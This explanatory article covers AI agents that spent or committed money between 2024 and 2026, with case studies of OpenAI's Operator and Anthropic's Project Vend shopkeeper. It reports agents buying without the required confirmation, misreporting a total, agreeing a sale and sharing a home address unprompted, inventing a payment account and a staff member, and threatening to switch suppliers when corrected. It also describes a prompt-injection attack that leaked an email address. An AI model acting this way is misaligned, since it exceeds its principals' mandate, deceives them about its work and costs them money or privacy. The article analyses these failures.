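# Financial losses and unconfirmed purchases by AI agents entrusted with money, 2024 to 2026

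## What does it mean to entrust money to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. The tools may be a web browser, an email account, a shop's checkout system or the keys to a store of cryptocurrency. According to *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, agents run on the same models as chatbots but in a loop, so they can take further steps while the user is looking elsewhere. The person or organisation an agent acts for is called its principal.

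OpenAI released one of the first consumer agents, Operator, in early 2025 as a preview for customers with a $200 subscription. By the autumn of 2026, Meta had launched Muse, an agent for the general public, and OpenAI had followed with a line of "always on" helpers. Some of these agents can spend money, and people have given them that ability in several ways, sometimes without meaning to.

### Four ways to hold spending power

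The simplest way to entrust money to an agent is to give it access to a shop account with a saved card. Operator works in its own web browser, and when a site asks for a password, the user takes over and types it in. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) recounts how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler logged Operator in to his grocery delivery services so that it could compare egg prices. It did not occur to him then that this also gave the agent access to his saved credit cards. An agent with access to an account can also spend its store credit. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, describes an agent from the startup Instinct that used a customer's store credit to buy her a bikini.

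An agent can also manage a shop's sales and stock budget. Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. In written instructions, excerpted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the company gave the model an opening balance, asked it to make a profit, and warned that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below $0. The model chose the stock and could change the prices at the checkout. The shop could therefore lose money through the model's prices as well as its purchases, for example by selling a metal cube for less than it cost.

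A crypto wallet consists of the keys that control assets on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Whoever holds the keys can sign a transfer. The network checks the signature but cannot check whether the owner wanted the payment. Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot created by OpenAI engineer Nik Pash, could send tokens this way. A wallet described as a bot's may, however, have been created by a person. The investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 to the bitcoin wallet of Truth Terminal, a bot that posts jokes and musings on X. DL News reported that the bot's maker, Andy Ayrey, confirmed he had created that wallet himself.

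Finally, an agent without access to any money may still cost its principal money if it can send messages from an account. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco startup, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, which took the story from the New York Times. Even if such a promise does not legally bind the principal, someone has to get out of the arrangement.

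### Mandate and access

The mandate is what the principal told the agent to do, including any stated limits. The access is what the agent could technically spend or commit, regardless of the mandate. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that using an agent is "similar to handing someone your keys and a to-do list". In her comparison, the to-do list is the mandate and the keys are the access.

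Suppose a woman asks an agent to find the cheapest printer that prints on both sides of the page, and logs it in to a shop where she has saved a card with $3,000 of unused credit. Her mandate is $0 because she asked only for information, but the agent's access is $3,000. If she had written "buy one for up to $80", the mandate would have been $80 and the access still $3,000. The agent could then have bought a printer for $140, which is $60 over the mandate, and the shop would have had no reason to refuse the order. If she keeps the $80 mandate but replaces the saved card with a prepaid card holding $100, the agent can overspend by at most $20. It can still pay $75 for a printer that does not work with her computer, and she would lose money even though the agent respected every limit she set.

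Agents tend to end up with more access than their mandate calls for because people grant it in advance and in bulk. Jordan Mauriello, the chief technology officer of SHI, told IT Brew in *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that people open up permissions to solve one specific problem and then forget to lock them again. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, had granted Muse "always allow" permissions for his Facebook Marketplace profile when he let it sell his keyboard. He still expected it to check with him before accepting an offer, but it agreed to a sale on its own and gave the buyer his home address. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* attributes the problem to a gap between permission for a task and approval of each action within it, which seems right. A person who asks an agent to "handle" a sale hasn't specified exactly what it may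 do, so the agent's software has to set the limits.

Some access does not let an agent spend money. Shane Mac, a startup chief executive, gave an agent read-only access to his bank accounts. The agent embarrassed him by posting his balances to a work chat, but it could not have moved any money.

### Checks before the payment

Two kinds of check can apply between the mandate and the payment. One is a confirmation step, where the agent must stop and get the principal's approval before it pays or commits. How well this works depends heavily on what triggers it. OpenAI's rule was that Operator should ask before any "significant" or irreversible action, including purchases, but the model itself had to recognise when to ask. It bought Fowler's eggs without asking, and OpenAI told him it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". Instinct's agent sends its user a link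 to approve before it pays by credit card. Annica Benning, the customer who received the bikini, says that she never approved the link, and that the order went through because store credit is not a card payment. If her explanation is correct, the check did not cover purchases made with store credit.

A spending cap is a limit on amounts that the payment system enforces even when the agent's judgement fails. Visa has said it will offer spending limits, required approval steps and approved merchants for agents' purchases, according to Fortune (2026). In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter of the identity company Nametag recommends a cruder cap that anyone can set up, a separate checking account with a limited balance. This works only if the bank refuses overdrafts. A number in the agent's instructions is part of the mandate rather than a cap, because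 the agent can fail to follow it. For example, Robb had set a minimum price for another item he was selling, and Muse appears to have told a buyer that he would take $100 less.

### What a loss amounts to, and whether it can come back

The size of a loss is easy to state for dollars on a card, but crypto tokens need two figures. Paper value is the quantity of an asset multiplied by its last traded price. Realised value is what someone received or paid when the asset changed hands. The two differ when a holding is large and buyers are few, because each sale uses up the buyers' highest offers and the next tokens sell for less.

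Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger about 53 million tokens with a paper value of about $441,000. SolanaFloor reported that the stranger sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, roughly 9% of that value. The price later rose, giving the same quantity a paper value of almost $550,000. Reports of the loss could use any of these figures, but the $40,000 is the only amount anybody was paid. A slower seller might have got more. The same caution applies to the memecoin that Truth Terminal promoted. A memecoin is a crypto token with no underlying business, whose price depends on attention. This one reached a total market value of just under $300 million, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, but nobody could have sold all of it for that amount.

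Whether the principal can recover a mistaken payment depends largely on which intermediaries handle it. Card payments go through a bank and a card network, which have procedures for returning money. US federal rules let consumers challenge unauthorised credit card charges and certain billing errors, as KSL explains in *Your AI can shop for you*. Consumers can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, according to Mondaq's legal analysis *Authorizing Agentic Payments*.

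The right to dispute a charge doesn't guarantee a refund. Jason Weitzman, a California entrepreneur, found hundreds of euros of gift card purchases that he traced to a third-party add-on for Claude. SFist reported in *East Bay Man Says His Bank Account Was Hacked Via Claude Add-On* (2026) that Chase denied his fraud claim because records of Claude-related transactions and his usual internet address suggested that he had authorised the charges. Anthropic, which attributed the charges to a compromise of his device, refunded him after a television station took up the case.

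Blockchain transfers don't go through a bank, so once the network has recorded a validly signed transfer, the assets normally come back only if the recipient returns them. The companies behind some tokens can freeze them, and an exchange can lock an account, but someone has to contact them before the recipient sells the assets. A $40 error in a crypto wallet may therefore be harder to undo than a $400 error on a credit card. The US Federal Trade Commission advises shoppers to use credit cards for their protections and to avoid sellers who accept only cryptocurrency, gift cards, wire transfers or payment apps, according to *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* from ConsumerAffairs. This advice predates most shopping agents but also applies well to them.

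### Five questions for every case

Press accounts often run the instruction, the permission and the outcome together under a phrase like "the AI went rogue". Five questions pull them apart:

1. What was the mandate? The principal's original wording is worth more than a paraphrase from after the loss.
2. What was the access? This includes cards, credit and permissions that the principal had forgotten about.
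3. What checks stood between the mandate and the money, and did they depend on the agent's own judgement?
4. What did the agent decide? "Decide" means here only that the model's output selected the action. Sometimes a person selected it, or an outsider planted the instruction.
5. Who lost how much, in realised value where that is known?

Whether the agent made the decision is often the hardest question to answer. According to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, Ayrey has admitted that Truth Terminal is semi-autonomous and often relies on human discretion, so an action in the bot's name may have been his.

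### How good the evidence is

Fowler wrote about a purchase made with his own money, and he had an alert from his card company and an itemised bill. OpenAI conceded that Operator had made a mistake. This evidence establishes what happened, but not why. His is the only report behind the AI Incident Database entry, *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol*, whose editors use the words "reportedly" and "alleged". An agent's own account of its spending deserves less trust than the bill, since Operator reported a total of $19.68 for the $31.43 purchase.

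Companies that report on their own experiments can publish details outsiders rarely see, such as Anthropic's instructions and its list of the shopkeeper's tools, but they also choose what to leave out. Anthropic charted the shop's finances without stating a total in the text. Its second report, *Project Vend* (2025), confirmed that the shop "lost money over time". The usual figures, a loss of $200 from a start of $1,000, are plausible but weakly sourced, since they come from da Costa's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*, an article on a gadget site.

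Organisers' numbers can conflict too. In the 2025 Alpha Arena contest, the research firm Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade in live markets. According to AI World, the aim was to maximise risk-adjusted returns. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which draws on a post by the firm's founder, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 finished with $4,126. That is a loss of about 59%, but Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts the loss at more than 62%.

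Blockchain records show exact amounts, times and wallets but not motives, so the explanation for Lobstar Wilde's transfer depends on Pash's own retrospective. Accounts of the incident differ slightly even on simple facts such as the number of tokens, which BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) gives as 52.4 million. Users' posts are the weakest evidence. Robb's screenshots show what Muse wrote to the buyer, but without logs from Meta they cannot establish why Muse treated the pickup as approved.

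These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because editors and readers pick them out for being striking, and people rarely write about purchases that go well. Near misses seldom get reported either, although a journalist described one in The Information's *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. The number of successful purchases is unknown, and in April 2026 Fortune (2026) still described adoption of agent shopping as relatively limited. Banks have since noticed agents in customers' accounts that seemed to do more than the customers had asked, but TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* points out that those reports establish no financial losses. Benning says her agent works perfectly 90% of the time, but that is one customer's impression after about a month. Alpha Arena comes closest to a fair count, since the organisers put up the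 money before they knew the results, but it covers only six models over 17 days.

The sums below mix money paid, money promised, trading results and paper values, so adding them up would be meaningless.

| Date | Agent | Mandate | Sum | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 2024 | Truth Terminal | Post on X; Andreessen's grant had no conditions | $50,000 received; memecoin near $300 million on paper | DL News, from Andreessen's post; Blockworks |
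| February 2025 | Operator | Find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery | $31.43 paid | The Washington Post, journalist's own account |
| Spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 as shopkeeper | Run an office shop at a profit | About $200 lost | Anthropic, on its own experiment; sum from da Costa |
| October to November 2025 | Six models in Alpha Arena | Maximise risk-adjusted returns | $10,000 each at the start; $4,126 to $12,231 at the end | ForkLog, from the founder's post |
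| February 2026 | Lobstar Wilde | Trade crypto with little oversight | About $441,000 on paper; about $40,000 realised | SolanaFloor, from blockchain records |
| By April 2026 | Tasklet agent | Secure a speaking slot at Davos | $30,000 fee agreed | CBS News, relaying the New York Times |
| September 2026 | Muse | Sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace | Sale agreed without approval; no cash loss reported | Los Angeles Times and Mint, from the user's account and screenshots |
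| By October 2026 | Instinct agent | Suggest alternatives to a returned swimsuit | Store credit, amount unreported | Mint, from the user's account |

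## Why did OpenAI's Operator buy eggs when it was asked only to find them?

The eggs cost Geoffrey Fowler $31.43. The sum is small, but few cases are as easy to reconstruct, because Fowler published the wording of his request and OpenAI had published, about two weeks earlier, how often Operator failed to ask for confirmation in the company's tests.

### From the request to the card alert

Fowler spent a week giving Operator everyday tasks. It booked a restaurant table and changed a Facebook privacy setting for him, but it got a calendar date wrong and could not negotiate with a live customer service agent. He also asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and then gave it his address. He describes this in The Washington Post as a simple research request. To carry it out, Operator needed his shop logins, which also exposed his saved cards.

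Operator first found eggs for $5.99 a dozen on a site called Mercato and noticed the site's $20 minimum order, which a single dozen would not meet. Fowler told Operator that it could add more eggs to check the final price. By his account, this was the only permission he gave that went beyond searching, and it concerned Mercato. Operator did not use that permission and switched to Instacart.

Operator then clicked around without sending any messages, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got an alert from his credit card app that he had just made a purchase on Instacart. Less than ten minutes had passed since his request. Operator reported the order in its chat window only afterwards.

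Leaving the computer while Operator worked was a normal way to use it. During OpenAI's launch demonstration, a presenter said of a restaurant booking that the user wouldn't have had to watch and could have done other things in the meantime, according to GoTranscript's transcript, *Introducing Operator*.

### The bill

Fowler later pieced together the charges. The eggs cost $13.19, more than double the Mercato price. Operator added a $3 tip and a $3 priority fee, and Instacart charged $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and $0.25 for a bag:

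$13.19 + $3.00 + $3.00 + $7.99 + $4.00 + $0.25 = $31.43

The eggs made up only 42% of the total. Without the tip and the priority fee, the same carton would have cost $25.43. Instacart's checkout may have added one or both by default, but a shopper looking for the cheapest eggs would be unlikely to pay a priority fee. Fowler could have bought four dozen eggs through Mercato for $23.96 plus any delivery charge, so the order was a poor one even if he had wanted Operator to buy something. Operator did decline an Instacart membership, so it was not simply accepting everything the site offered.

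Operator reported a price of $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler thinks Instacart's checkout screen probably obscured some of the fees. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because no combination of the charges on his bill adds up to $19.68. Either the screen showed at least one amount that differed from the final charge, or Operator misread or miscalculated something. A user who relied on Operator's report instead of the card alert would have had the wrong price.

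### How Operator worked

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent viewed web pages as screenshots and acted on them by clicking, scrolling and typing. After each action, it looked at the changed page and chose its next action. Operator ran in a browser that OpenAI hosted and used the same buttons as a human customer, so shops did not have to build a special connection for it.

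The *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the launch, describes two ways OpenAI trained the underlying model. Supervised learning, in which a model learns from worked examples, taught it to read screens and click accurately. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, taught it to reason and correct errors.

Reading a screen from an image is error-prone. When Fowler asked Operator to look for a cheaper internet plan, it told him about one for $13 a month. Operator had missed a minus sign, and Comcast was offering a plan that cost $13 less than his current one. OpenAI had also seen such mistakes in its own tests when the model had to copy a Bitcoin wallet address, because it almost always read the characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them.

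Three safeguards might have stopped the egg order. One was takeover mode, in which the user takes control to enter passwords or payment details. In the launch demonstration, OpenAI's staff used it to enter a credit card themselves, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that day. But Fowler's card was already on file with Instacart, so the purchase could go through without a takeover.

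Watch mode, which pauses Operator when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, did not prevent the purchase either. OpenAI required it on particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services. Since the order went through while Fowler was away, watch mode presumably did not apply to Instacart.

The remaining safeguard was the confirmation step. OpenAI had promised that Operator would ask before significant actions, and its first example was submitting an order. OpenAI had trained the model to ask, but the order button worked whether or not it did. The model had to recognise from a screenshot that its next click would commit the user's money, and then write a question instead of clicking. OpenAI also ran a second model that could pause Operator, but it looked for signs of prompt injection, which an ordinary checkout page doesn't contain.

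The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy of Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's request, and Willison quoted from it in January 2025. Under these instructions, Operator had to ask for confirmation "before the final step of any task with external side effects", including purchases, and was not to ask before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. To follow both instructions, the model had to identify the final step. This is hard when the task is to find a delivered price, because a shop may show all its fees only near the end of the checkout. A price search can then involve nearly the same clicks as a purchase, up to the one that places the order.

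Rehberger soon demonstrated another way Operator could fail to ask for confirmation when it should. Operator usually asked before it submitted a form, but some web pages send text to their server as the user types, without a submit button. He planted instructions on a page that Operator would read and got it to copy a private email address from a logged-in account into such a text box. The address leaked before Operator reached any step it treated as a submission. Unlike the Instacart purchase, this was a deliberate attack, but in both cases Operator took an action with real consequences without stopping to ask.

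### How often Operator asked in OpenAI's tests

Before release, OpenAI gave the model 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, with the safeguards switched off. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food delivery order.

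OpenAI then tested the confirmation step on 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it.

If that rate holds for purchases, Operator would place about 8 of every 100 orders without asking:

100 × (1 − 0.92) = 8

The chance of at least one unconfirmed order is about 57% after ten purchases (1 − 0.92¹⁰). Most of these orders would do no harm, because the user wanted to buy something and Operator picked the right item. A loss requires a mistake as well as a missed confirmation. Suppose 13 of 100 purchases contain a mistake, as in the first test, and Operator misses 8% of confirmations whether or not it has made a mistake. Then about one purchase in 100 would be both wrong and unconfirmed (13 × 0.08 ≈ 1). This fits OpenAI's statement that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%.

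The calculation assumes that users catch every mistake when Operator asks them to confirm. It also assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent, which is doubtful. A model that has lost track of the user's request for only a price may, for the same reason, treat the order as already approved. Missed confirmations would then be more common in the cases where they matter most, and the rate of harmful purchases would be higher than one in 100.

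The 92% figure may also not hold for purchases. The test had 607 tasks in 20 categories, an average of about 30 per category, and OpenAI did not publish results by category at launch, so the rate for purchases could have been higher or lower. In OpenAI's two published examples, the user asks Operator to send an email or delete a batch of notifications, and Operator checks before doing so. If the other tasks resembled these, the test measured how often Operator asked for confirmation before doing what the user had requested, whereas Fowler had not requested a purchase.

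### Ambiguity, access or a broken promise

In its reply to Fowler, OpenAI admitted that Operator "occasionally" failed to send confirmations, which suggests the company knew of other cases. It had already begun making changes, including "stricter confirmation requirements" for transactions and better detection of ambiguous situations where the model should ask the user by default. OpenAI did not release a log of the model's reasoning, so any explanation of why Operator clicked the button is partly guesswork.

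The mention of ambiguous situations suggests that Fowler's request may have been unclear. He asked for eggs he could "have delivered", supplied an address, logged in to shops and allowed Operator to put eggs in a cart. A human assistant might have concluded that he wanted to buy them. OpenAI had also promoted Operator as a tool for ordering groceries, with Instacart among its launch partners, and the training examples may well have included completed grocery purchases. This could have made the model more likely to complete the order, although OpenAI has published nothing to confirm it.

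Fowler's other test weakens this explanation. He had asked Operator to go into his Comcast account and see if it could find him a less expensive plan. The wording was very similar and he had logged Operator in there too, but it reported the plan without switching him to it. One run on each site isn't much evidence, but it shows that Operator could treat "find" as a request for information. More importantly, ambiguity can explain why Operator thought he wanted a purchase, but not why it didn't ask him to confirm it. OpenAI's policy required confirmation even when a user had plainly asked for a purchase, and confirmation is most useful when the request is unclear.

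The saved card was necessary for the loss, so others may blame excessive access, but it does not explain the model's choice to buy. Without the saved cards, Operator would have needed Fowler to take over and enter a card number. Willison had recommended something similar on launch day, advising users to start a fresh session for each task, supply payment details only once Operator reached the checkout, and wipe the session straight afterwards. It would still be odd to call the login a misuse of the product, because Operator could not do the search without it and OpenAI's own launch page suggested restocking groceries on Instacart as a task to repeat.

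The best-supported explanation is that Operator failed to do what OpenAI had said it should do. OpenAI's promise explicitly covered this kind of action, and the company conceded the failure. The safeguard was a habit the model had learned imperfectly. Fowler's statements that the agent "went rogue" and "actively broke out of safety guardrails" wrongly suggest that it overcame a barrier. *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database classifies the case as unintentional and as a lack of capability or robustness. An automated classifier assigned those labels, so they are weak evidence, but they describe what happened better than "rogue" does.

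OpenAI had published an 8% miss rate for Operator's confirmation requests on 23 January 2025, and the database dates the incident to 7 February. With an 8% miss rate and enough customers buying things, someone was bound to receive an order they had not confirmed. The launch page warned that Operator might make mistakes, but customers had to read the system card to learn how often it failed to ask.

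### What OpenAI has measured since

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) replaced the model behind Operator with a version of o3, one of its reasoning models, and reran the confirmation test. The average confirmation rate rose from 92% to 94%, and the new model asked for confirmation in 100% of financial transactions. This was the first separate figure for the kind of action that had cost Fowler money. OpenAI did not say how many transactions the test included. If there were about 30, the average size of a category in the test, a model that skipped one confirmation in 20 would have roughly a one in five chance of a perfect score (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

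In July 2025, Operator became part of ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI announced that it would close the separate site. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a confirmation rate of 91.0% for the new agent. It also lists rates of 90.8% and 92.1% for the two versions of Operator, slightly lower than before. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because many apparent failures were evaluation errors. The rate for financial transactions was again 100%, and the rate for high-stakes communications was 99.9%. A rate of 99.9% requires at least several hundred trials, so the financial figure may also be better supported than it was in May, but OpenAI again gave no count.

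OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse some high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between financial accounts, even if the user approved them. In testing, it refused 89% of these tasks, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for the o3 version, although it kept a perfect score on another safeguard.

Until March 2026, OpenAI had trained a single confirmation policy into the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a model trained to follow whatever confirmation policy its instructions contain, within rules that OpenAI sets for high-risk actions. Operator's system prompt had already contained a rule about confirmations, but under the new design OpenAI can rewrite the policy quickly if it discovers a problem, and developers who build products on the model can adjust the policy for their users. Whether such a product stops before a purchase may therefore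 depend on its developer's choices as well as on the model.

OpenAI also introduced a new version of the test, so the 2026 results are not comparable with those from 2025. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 100% on financial transactions, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported the same score for its successor. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported 98% for Sol and Terra and 100% for Luna, the smallest of the three new models.

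| Date | Model | Confirmations overall (2025) or in the general category (2026) | Financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator, based on GPT-4o | 92% (90.8% in the July 2025 card) | No separate figure |
| May 2025 | Operator, based on o3 | 94% (92.1% in the July 2025 card) | 100% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 100% |
| March 2026, new test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% |
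| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | 93%, 94%, 93% | 98%, 98%, 100% |

At 98%, an agent would place about 2 of every 100 orders without asking, a quarter of the number implied by Operator's launch figure. The drop from 100% may be noise, since a single miss in 50 transactions would produce it and the 2026 cards don't state the number of tasks. A score printed as 1.00 could also have been rounded up from a test with one miss in 200. OpenAI seems to have made confirmations before payments much more reliable than confirmations in general, where the rate has stayed between 91% and 94%.

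These figures still provide little information about the failure Fowler encountered, in which the agent bought something nobody had asked it to buy. In tests of coding agents, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions the user had not asked for, although this remained rare. Tests on code can't establish a rate for shopping, but they are a reason not to assume that the problem has disappeared in newer models.

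A perfect test score also does not guarantee that an agent will behave reliably outside the test. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The note concerns the company's alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended, but the same reasoning applies to purchases. A test set contains the checkout pages and requests that its designers thought of, which may not have included Fowler's combination of a price search, a saved card and a change of shop. On its help page for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tells users that confirmations and its other safeguards do not eliminate all risks.

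Developers could make agents ask more often, but the interruptions would make them less useful. Fowler himself counted Operator's constant pauses for information among its biggest limitations. Futurism's *Double Agent* says that ChatGPT agent's required approvals are good for safety but undercut the usefulness of a tool that is supposed to work on its own. OpenAI now also tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the undesirable behaviours of its models. People differ in how many interruptions they will accept to protect their money, so it would make sense to let them choose. By March 2026 OpenAI was technically able to let users make their own confirmation policy stricter, but it did not offer them the option when it launched GPT-5.4 Thinking.

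## How did Anthropic's AI shopkeeper lose money, and did later versions stop losing it?

The agent that ran Anthropic's office shop in the spring of 2025 lost money because it sold goods for less than they had cost and let customers talk it into discounts and gifts. Later versions made far fewer loss-making sales in Anthropic's offices, but they still gave stock away when people pushed hard enough. Anthropic's partner in the project, the AI safety company Andon Labs, has since put agents in charge of a boutique and a café. Neither had made a profit by the latest reports, from September and November 2026.

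### What the shopkeeper controlled

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent that ran it was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that Anthropic nicknamed Claudius. In the part of the instructions that Anthropic published, the company told Claudius to make a profit, stock popular products from wholesalers, and not order much more than the machine and the storeroom could hold. The published part includes no minimum profit margin, no rule on discounts and no limit on the price of a single purchase. Its only financial limit is the bankruptcy warning, which would apply only once the money had gone.

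Claudius could set prices, search the web, chat with customers on the messaging service Slack and write notes to itself. It needed the notes because a month of trading produced more text than fits in a context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. It ordered stock by email, but its messages went only to Andon Labs, whose staff posed as the wholesaler. They also restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

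Claudius therefore could not pay a real supplier by itself. But Anthropic doesn't mention anyone blocking an order for being a bad deal, so in practice Claudius decided how the shop spent its money.

### Cubes, discounts and an invented account

Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's net value to a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius priced below what it had paid. An employee had jokingly asked Claudius to stock a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted "specialty metal items" too. Claudius quoted them prices without finding out what the cubes cost.

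Discounts made the pricing worse. Employees asked for them on Slack, and Claudius handed out discount codes, then let other customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also offered 25% off to Anthropic employees. One of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, so the offer effectively cut prices by almost 25% across the shop. With a 25% discount, a seller has to set the list price a third above cost to break even.

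A single sale shows how the two mistakes combine. The numbers here are invented, since Anthropic did not publish the price of a cube. Suppose a cube costs the shop $60, Claudius quotes $50 without checking, and the customer uses a 25% code:

$50 × 0.75 = $37.50

$37.50 − $60 = −$22.50

Without the code, the shop would have lost $10. Claudius would have had to quote $80 to break even with the code. If the shop earns $1 on each can of soft drink, it has to sell 23 cans to make up for the loss on this cube. Selling 20 cubes on the same terms would lose $450.

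Claudius also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. At the invented price above, one free cube would wipe out the profit on 60 cans.

For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into a made-up account on Venmo, a payment app. Anthropic does not say whether anyone tried to, or whether any money went missing. A customer could have lost the payment to a stranger with an account under that name, and the shop would have lost any goods it had already handed over.

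Claudius also missed chances to make money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, passing up about $85 before delivery costs. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that a neighboring employee fridge held the same drink for free. It raised a price in response to demand only once, for Sumo Citrus, from $2.50 to $2.95.

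Correcting Claudius had little lasting effect. When an employee made the remark about the 99%, Claudius praised the point and announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The size of the loss is uncertain. The press reported a loss of about $200 from an opening $1,000, which is consistent with Anthropic's account that the shop failed to make money but did not go bankrupt. Anthropic's chart tracks net value, which presumably includes unsold stock as well as cash, so the result depends partly on the value of the leftover cubes. If the loss was about $200, the Irn-Bru sale would have recovered more than 40% of it. Much of the lost money went to Anthropic's own employees, who bought the cubes cheaply.

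Claudius was unreliable in ways that could have cost a real business more. On 31 March it reported a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service, which an agent with a working email account and a list of real suppliers might have done. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family.

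### What Anthropic changed

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on.

Several of the changes directly addressed the earlier losses. The inventory system now always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, so it no longer had to remember or look up the cost. In the invented example, Claudius would have seen the $60 cost before it quoted $50. It could still have quoted $50, because the checkout did not enforce a minimum price.

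Anthropic also instructed Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools whenever someone requested a new product, rather than reply at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Prices rose and waits got longer under the new procedure. Anthropic counts it among the most effective changes, and says it had rediscovered why organisations have bureaucracy.

A new tool for creating payment links let Claudius collect the money before it ordered anything. This matters most for special orders, because if a customer asks for an engraved cube and then changes their mind, a shop that has already bought it may not be able to sell it to anyone else.

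Finally, Anthropic gave Claudius a web browser but no way to pay through it, so a person always checked a purchase first. This confirmation step was more reliable than Operator's because Claudius could not place an order itself. But the check covered only purchases, so Claudius could still lower a price, grant a refund or give something away without asking anyone at Anthropic.

Anthropic added a separate agent, Clothius, to design and order custom merchandise. Many of its products made a decent profit, and it even made money on some tungsten cubes, which became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave the cubes itself. Anthropic does not say whether the shop's profits account for the cost of the machine or of running the models. If they leave out both, the charts overstate how profitable the business was.

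It's also hard to tell which change helped most, because Anthropic kept altering the models, tools and instructions. Anthropic says it helped that its staff had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the recovery wasn't due to improvements in the shopkeeper.

### A chief executive with the same weaknesses

Anthropic also tried giving Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive. Seymour Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it on a Slack channel. In one message, Seymour Cash wrote that all financial decisions needed its approval and that nothing could sell at a margin below 50%. In the same message, it gave quarterly revenue as $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and the gap as $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80.

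After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour Cash turned down more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many.

Meanwhile, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. These can cost more than the discounts they replace. A 25% discount on a $40 shirt costs the shop $10, while a full refund costs $40, so one extra refund cancels the saving from four avoided discounts. Anthropic published how the number of refunds and credits changed, but not their value. It concluded that the business may have started making money despite its chief executive.

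The likely reason is that both agents ran on the same underlying model, so a customer's story that persuaded Claudius would probably persuade Seymour Cash too. The two also distracted each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that the agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". More forceful instructions eventually stopped this.

### Onions and wages

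Two episodes in the second phase involved promises rather than purchases. In one, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop.

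The shop would therefore never have handled an onion. It would have been betting on the price. The supplier quotes that Seymour Cash had found ran from $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and at $0.80 the shop would have owed $60:

400 × ($0.80 − $0.65) = $60

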